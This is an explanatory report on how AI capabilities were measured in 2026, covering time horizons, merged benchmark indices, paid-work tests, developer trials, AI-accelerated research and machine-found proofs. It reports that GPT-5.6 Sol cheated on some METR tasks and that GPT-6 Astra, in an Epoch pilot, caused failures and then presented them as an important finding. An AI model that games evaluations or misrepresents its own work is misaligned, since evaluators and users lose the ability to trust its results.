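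People could then review the patches as well as running the tests, as METR's maintainers did. Review costs more, and it requires a human baseline because even good human work is often rejected. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written patches that had already been merged, so human contributors would have failed a rule requiring 90% acceptance.

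## Do tests built on longer tasks and paid work give a better signal?

Most SWE-bench Verified tasks are repairs that an engineer could finish within an hour, and a program grades them. Evaluators have built tests that are closer to real jobs, using longer tasks and the kind of work that clients and employers pay for. These tests still showed differences between models after older benchmarks saturated, but their results give conflicting impressions of how close AI is to doing professional work. In autumn 2026, the top score was 75.5% on one test of professional tasks and 12% on another.

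### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR publishes the best-known series of time-horizon estimates. A model with a two-hour horizon has roughly an even chance of completing a software task that takes a human expert two hours. The two hours indicate the task's difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than the expert.

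METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can, and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

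The model attempts every task six times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve, a smooth S-shaped line fitted against the logarithm of task length. It can be written as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the curve falls. METR chooses the h and b that best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the curve is at 50% whatever the value of b.

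Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 2 hours and b = 1. The model's predicted success rate is then 89% on 15-minute tasks, 67% on one-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The curve crosses 80% at 30 minutes, so the model's 80% time horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

Real results are less smooth. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length is only part of what makes a task hard for AI. The human times come from people who had never seen the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelance contractor. An employee who knew the code would probably need less time.

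Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. Recent growth has been faster, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives its doubling time as four months.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Such errors have little effect on the growth rate because they affect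 all models alike. If every task takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people.

Multiplying the length of a task by a given amount does not always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extrapolated from the years when models were moving through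 the 2-to-30-minute range would have mistaken some of that easy progress for a general trend.

### Too few long tasks

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By early March, Cotra had concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

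Cotra did not take the 12-hour figure literally, however. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about two years of progress at the long-run doubling rate. To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and by then it had few. METR also had to guess human completion times most often for the longest tasks.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long, so the result on one task changes the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable. Small decisions in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR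 (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

Cheating made things worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and in June 2026 METR gave three figures for it:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours |
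| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three robust. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that is true.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the METR measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. They found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. But adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert time. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one expert, even if everyone succeeded at the first attempt. For many of its new tasks, METR uses estimated human times instead, which saves this work but makes the horizons less certain.

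### Horizons depend on how cheaply the work can be checked

A program can check the answers to METR's original tasks, which isn't true of much paid work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported in 2026 that horizons are far longer on software tasks that are easy to verify than on other software tasks. For example, an AI rewriting a large program in another language can run the old and new versions on the same inputs, find where they differ, and keep making corrections for days. It has no such check when deciding which program a company should write next.

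Automatic checking also helps in training, because developers can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reinforce the attempts that pass. Epoch AI analysed whether AI progress had sped up and found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

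In one of METR's November tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a single time horizon can be misleading, even for one model. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is already enormous. Naam compared horizons derived from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gave the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times the horizon from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon from Google's (about 9 minutes).

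The comparison has two weak points. First, the 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated to task lengths at which METR does not trust even its direct measurements. Second, some of the employees' requests may be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests. In the earlier example, with b = 1, the 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon. If 15% of the requests were impossible, the model would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which it would do at a sixteenth of that 50% horizon. If 19% were impossible, the 80% horizon would shrink to a twentieth of its original length, and if more than 20% were, the model could not reach 80% at any length.

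Impossible requests could therefore account for some or nearly all of the gap, depending on what share of the requests were impossible, which outsiders do not know. The direction of Naam's result is still credible, because METR also found in its own follow-up work that AI does substantially worse when people judge its output as a whole than when a program scores it.

### One scale for many benchmarks

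Saturation would matter less if evaluators could move to a harder benchmark without losing the comparison with older models. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Its method, which Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is similar to the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that

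expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, one with difficulty 150 and the other with difficulty 174. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on the first and 8% on the second. A model with a capability of 174 should score 92% and 50%. The stronger model has nearly saturated the first benchmark, but the second can still distinguish it from better models. Models that never took the same test end up on the same scale, provided enough other models took both tests.

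On 11 November 2026 Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace a five-point gain takes a little over four months, but this one took about two. A week later Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

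Two models ahead of the trend are some evidence of acceleration, but the index is less exact than it looks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November GPT-6 Astra was at 169. The scores changed because Epoch revises its estimates as new results come in. A three-point revision is more than half the margin of the November record, so any threshold based on the index needs to specify an edition.

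The single number also leaves out differences between kinds of work. Lee split the index by subject and found that GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics with a record 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. The scale also doesn't link any score to the ability to do a job. The index ranks models and shows whether progress is speeding up, but a forecaster who wanted to announce AGI at 180 or 200 would have to justify that threshold some other way.

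### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Some tests use tasks based on paid work. OpenAI released one, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks, based on things they had produced at work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

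Other experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. When the test launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 83%, and developers have released several stronger models since.

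The 83% score is how often graders liked the AI's output at least as much as one professional's, on tasks that came with complete instructions and all the necessary files. It doesn't measure the share of professional work that the model could do. Ties also raise the score. If an AI and a person were equally good and graders called a tie in a fifth of the comparisons, the AI would win or tie 60% of the time. The score also doesn't show how bad the losses were. An accountant whose work is usually better than a colleague's, but who invents a figure in one report out of twenty, is not a satisfactory replacement for that colleague.

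The Remote Labor Index, published a month after GDPval by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gave almost the opposite result. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The projects had taken them about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as finished work.

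The best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), and GPT-5 passed four. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or in an unusable form. These results are more than a year old and predate every model in the table of time horizons above, so they are a baseline for measuring progress, but they don't show what AI can do at the end of 2026.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index tested AI on paid work a month apart, but GDPval found near parity with professionals and the Remote Labor Index found near-total failure. Differences in tasks and grading help explain the gap. The Remote Labor Index's projects were longer, and many required video, sound or 3D models, which language models handled badly. GDPval's tasks mostly ended in documents, spreadsheets and slides. GDPval also grades an entry by comparing it with another answer, while the Remote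 Labor Index requires work good enough to hand to a client. An AI could easily win half of its comparisons even if a client would have to fix something in nearly all of its work.

The same disagreement has continued with newer tests. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, consists of tasks several hours long in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5%, give or take 4.7 points, for Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that covers the chip and AI industries, published GDPx, a test with 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12%. Neither percentage measures the share of professional work that AI can do, because the scores mostly reflect which tasks the makers chose and how strictly they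 graded.

GDPval chooses its fields by their share of GDP. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider this a mistake because they expect AI's impact to be concentrated where customers can justify paying for the best models. GDPx therefore leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for tracking the best models, but it makes GDPx a poor test of the definitions of AGI that refer to 95% of economic activity or 90% of knowledge work, since those definitions also count less profitable jobs.

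Benchmarks as a group cover different kinds of work very unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang et al., 2026) matched 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with more than 72,000 tasks in total, to US occupations. The tasks clustered in programming, while most employment and economic value lay elsewhere, so high scores on all 43 would be little evidence of how well agents can do most jobs.

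More tasks from more occupations would fix only part of this. In February 2026 Epoch AI argued that even realistic benchmarks miss what makes a job hard to automate. Test designers have to separate each task from the work around it. In most jobs, people also have to notice that the task needs doing, find out what the client really wants, and deal with colleagues who have other plans. METR gives similar reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate an eight-hour working day.

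### Epoch AI's attempts to automate its own work

Employers can test AI on work they already understand and judge the results as they would judge their staff's work. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried this in February 2026 with tasks from Ho's own job. AI failed all of them, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade.

Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October, giving six models 11 tasks drawn from its regular work, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Staff graded the output against a checklist of what they would expect from a human colleague. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be content to hand the task over to a model.

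Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warned against treating this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements first. The work on every task would have been sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and produced one too crowded to get its point across.

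A mistake like the one in the pilot experiment reduces the value of the work by more than the points it loses on the rubric. Someone who has to check every step for such errors may save little time, even if most of the steps are right. This could explain some of the gap between high benchmark scores and modest economic effects. It also implies that the effects could arrive abruptly, because a task still needs a person when AI gets 90% of it right and stops needing one only at 100%.

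By October, Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch partly automated that task in its daily work and dropped it from the evaluation. Dropping it was reasonable for a test of what AI still cannot do, but it makes the average score a weaker indicator. If Epoch removes each task as AI masters it, the score could stay near 65% while the number of tasks left to humans shrinks. The series would be better if it also reported the number of retired tasks.

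Epoch published a new round in November with six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so having them check their own work would not have fixed these faults.

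The 17-point gap is the best evidence for realistic tests, because it shows a difference between two models that dozens of merged benchmarks had not shown. It is not conclusive, since with about a dozen tasks, two or three unusual results could produce much of the gap. The graders also knew what Epoch likes, and a different employer might have preferred GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Trials of developers at work

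Even a perfect test of what AI can do alone would not show whether it makes people more productive. METR has studied this with randomised trials. The first, in 2025, involved 16 experienced developers and 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a reason to be wary of surveys, since one given to these developers would have shown a large gain even though their work had slowed down. The slowdown may not apply more widely, because the developers knew their projects better than any model did and the models dated from early 2025.

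When METR repeated the trial later that year, the design began to fail because AI had become more useful. In February 2026 METR reported that developers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took about 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI would probably have saved the most time on those tasks.

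As AI improves, more people will refuse to work without it, so trials that require them to do so will be least reliable when the results matter most. METR's newest design avoids this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a language model's training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

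The first two trials compared AI with no AI, while the third compared a new model with an older one, so together they don't show that AI went from slowing developers by 19% to making them 1.8 times as fast. The third also used a single task whose result a computer can measure in seconds, the kind of work on which AI does best. That trial is good evidence that, on such work, one generation of models can make a large practical difference to people who already use AI.

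### Is the extra realism worth the cost?

A program can grade SWE-bench Verified in hours at little cost. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model on its time-horizon tasks, partly because people have to review suspected cheating, and it skips some important releases. GDPval's graders typically spend more than an hour on each comparison. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index can rise five points in two months, so developers may have already replaced a model by the time a slow test of it is finished.

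Human graders also disagree. OpenAI found that two experts comparing the same pair of GDPval answers agreed 71% of the time, and in METR's review of software patches, maintainers rejected about a third of the human work that their projects had already accepted. An AI grader is cheaper, but OpenAI's agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and a model that favors its own output is unsuitable for grading it. Evaluators can reduce the problem by mixing in human work, hiding who produced what, and reporting AI scores relative to human scores. Epoch's rubric gives 100% to work that its staff would accept, but it would be useful to know how often the staff's own work scores 100%.

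Even an expensive, realistic test gives strong evidence only about the work it includes. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI has arrived, meaning AI that can do 90% of knowledge work jobs, and then learns that no model met Epoch's standard on any task. If Epoch's jobs were a random draw from all knowledge work, AGI would fail at them only about one time in ten, and the observer's estimate would fall to about 1%. But research jobs are probably harder than average. If there were an even chance that they were among the 10% of jobs that AGI by this definition might not be able to do, the estimate would fall only to about 5%.

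Adding more realistic research tasks at Epoch would hardly change that calculation, but adding a few tasks from an insurer, a law firm, a hospital's billing department and a newspaper would change it a great deal, because AI that could do 90% of knowledge work would be very unlikely to fail at all of them. An evaluator with money for only 50 tasks would therefore learn more about AGI by taking five from each of ten unrelated employers than by taking all 50 from one.

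## Are faster AI research and scientific breakthroughs better signs of superhuman AI?

AI companies employ a tiny fraction of the world's knowledge workers, so automating their research would fall far short of AGI by any definition based on the share of all jobs. Forecasters still watch this research closely because AI that speeds it up helps to build better AI, which can then speed it up further. Davidson (2026) describes this loop in *Updates from METR report*. If the loop is strong enough, progress could keep accelerating even with a fixed supply of computing power. The change would begin inside a few companies, perhaps well before it affected economic growth statistics.

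Davidson thinks the loop could still stall. Researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a company with ten times as many ideas may simply have a longer queue for its computers.

### The superhuman coder and the progress multiplier

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a study behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defines one milestone on this path, the superhuman coder, by what a leading AI company could do with it. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, and each copy would on average finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers could run 6,000 copies, each needing an average of one hour for a task that takes the best engineer 30 hours.

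The definition covers writing the code for an experiment, but not thinking of the experiment or deciding whether to run it. It also depends on computing power, so the same model could qualify as a superhuman coder at one company but not at another with less computing power. This makes the milestone more useful in a forecasting model than as a sign to watch for. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for reaching it was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

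The scenario describes the effect on research with an AI research progress multiplier, which is the rate at which a company improves its algorithms with AI's help divided by its rate without AI. With a multiplier of 3, the company makes a year of algorithmic progress in four months. Overall progress speeds up less because it also depends on growth in computing power. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally, as Jurkovic assumed for 2024, a multiplier of 3 only doubles the rate of overall progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2).

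Nobody can observe how fast an AI company's research would progress without AI. Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022 to 2024 had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster (a multiplier of 1.03 to 1.3), but better estimates have to start from something people can count.

### Code, surveys and efficiency

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but the share of code it writes is a poor guide to the multiplier. Suppose engineers spent 30% of their time writing code and AI cut that to nothing. AI would write all the code, but the engineers would work only 1.4 times as fast (1/0.7). A share already near 100% also can't rise much, however much the models improve.

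The amount of code has no such ceiling. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents have more than doubled what individual researchers achieve. If coding took half of their time and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise suggests that the other work limits output less than that. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and a commenter objected that easier coding might let a company test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

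Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. On 8% of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026, the day's changes would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more in total, up from 2% a year earlier. But the highest of the three estimates was typically 2.5 times the lowest, and Epoch treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

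Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic employees have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Such answers can be badly wrong, as METR's 2025 trial of developers showed. Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR (2026) considered the survey little evidence about the risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence.

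Algorithmic efficiency is closer to what the multiplier describes. It measures how much less computing power developers need to reach a given level of ability. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, estimate that it improves about sixfold a year. But the gain from a new method can depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Someone who tested the method only on small models would miss nearly all of its value.

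Outsiders also have to guess how much computing power went into each model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for the company's models had typically been too high. Anyone who relied on those estimates would have credited computing power with some of the progress that came from better algorithms.

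### METR's study of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. These results concern well-specified tasks.

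METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. If these estimates are right, the rate of progress doubled, but would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI therefore multiplied the rate of overall progress by about 1.7 (2/1.2), and that of algorithmic progress by more.

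Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would mean for the researchers. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the study. The calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the whole.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of the work, so researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done.
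3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months at the higher speed, the necessary gain might be about ten times.

Ten is close to the 12 that employees reported, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because the second step depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If researchers' work had a weight of 70%, improving algorithms three times as fast would require 4.8 times as much work rather than nine.

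The doubling may also have less to do with automated research than METR believes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a blogger's running thread, points out that OpenAI roughly doubled its pace of progress in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough then. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024 but had one of similar size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-off gain later.

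METR accepted that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now accounts for most of it, so readers can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation. Further data should help, because progress would keep accelerating under a strong feedback loop but would hold steady at a higher speed after a one-off improvement.

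### Why did pretraining loss fall so quickly in 2026?

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token, and 0.76 to 47%.

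In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that this measure is central to understanding AI progress because developers' other methods mostly draw on intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Pachocki published the figures in the hope that developers would agree on shared safety limits.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The exact ratio is sensitive to small changes in the old rate, which was close to zero. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later put the ratio at four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

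Automated research could have produced the break, but so could a backlog of ordinary human research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, noted that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, the company could apply all that research and use the computing power it had acquired in the meantime. Anthropic's data fit this explanation fairly well, because its models' loss had kept falling before 2026 and showed a less distinct break, as one would expect if OpenAI was partly catching up.

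The measurement may have exaggerated the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new method needs 10% fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicts the code equally well has an 11% higher loss per token, because each token carries more information. That would have made the old trend look too flat by hiding some of the earlier progress. It could not have caused the fall in 2026, two years after the change. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small.

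Even an accurate loss curve leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, and Kaplan points out that this stage doesn't affect pretraining loss. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though its products improved enormously. OpenAI's loss also shows a break that METR did not find in its own capability index or Epoch's. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which improves test results but not loss.

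So pretraining loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, and a forecaster should not use it alone. It does help to separate the two explanations of the break. If the rate drops once OpenAI has caught up, the backlog was probably the main cause. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the 2026 rate and almost three years at the old rate. However, there is little reason to choose 0.70 in advance, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, remarked about the published curve.

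### Proofs that no person had found

Proofs of famous open problems are easier to interpret than the speed of a company's internal AI research, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody knew, and a computer can check the proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI released the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space it takes to turn a needle, in every dimension; human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

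According to *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, mathematicians at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, with a proof about 17 million lines long in Lean. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Later that month OpenAI published a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. This means the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI wasn't repeating expert opinion here either.

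Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to read all 17 million lines. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This makes the mathematics much harder to dispute than a benchmark score, though a bet on it could still go wrong. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved in late November, so a bet that depended on its list would have remained open.

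The three results show that AI is superhuman at proving precisely stated theorems, since the best mathematicians had tried for decades and failed. They are much weaker evidence about AI's ability to do ordinary work, largely because proofs can be checked reliably, which makes a model useful even if most of its attempts fail. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts, and Lean will identify the correct proof. A model that drafted legal advice with the same success rate would be useless, because a lawyer would have to read 500 drafts to find the good ones. A famous conjecture also specifies exactly what has to be proved, while few office tasks are specified so completely. In the same month as the Riemann proof, Epoch found that no model met its standard for employees on any of Epoch's own tasks.

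Experimental science lies somewhere in between. A biologist can check many predictions, but each one may take weeks in a laboratory. 虎嗅网 reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was coming, but thought AI still lacked specialised know-how, pipelines and experiments.

AI research resembles mathematics more than most office work does, because a computer can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. An agent can therefore try many ideas and keep the ones that work. OpenAI has suggested that pretraining could conceivably see many rapid advances as soon as 2027, as mathematics has. This is more plausible than the same forecast for law or management. But checking a proof takes little computation, while testing a training method at full scale can take a large share of a company's computers for months.

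In September 2026, before all three of these proofs, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark. They said that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

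Proofs were a good proxy when people wrote them, because proving a great theorem usually required developing ideas that others could learn and reuse. A machine-checked proof of 17 million lines may or may not contain such ideas. One way to find out is to see whether mathematicians use its methods on other problems, but that would take years. A forecaster can use the proofs themselves as an early sign of superhuman proof-finding, but would need the slower test to identify superhuman mathematics in the medallists' sense.

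### What can outsiders see?

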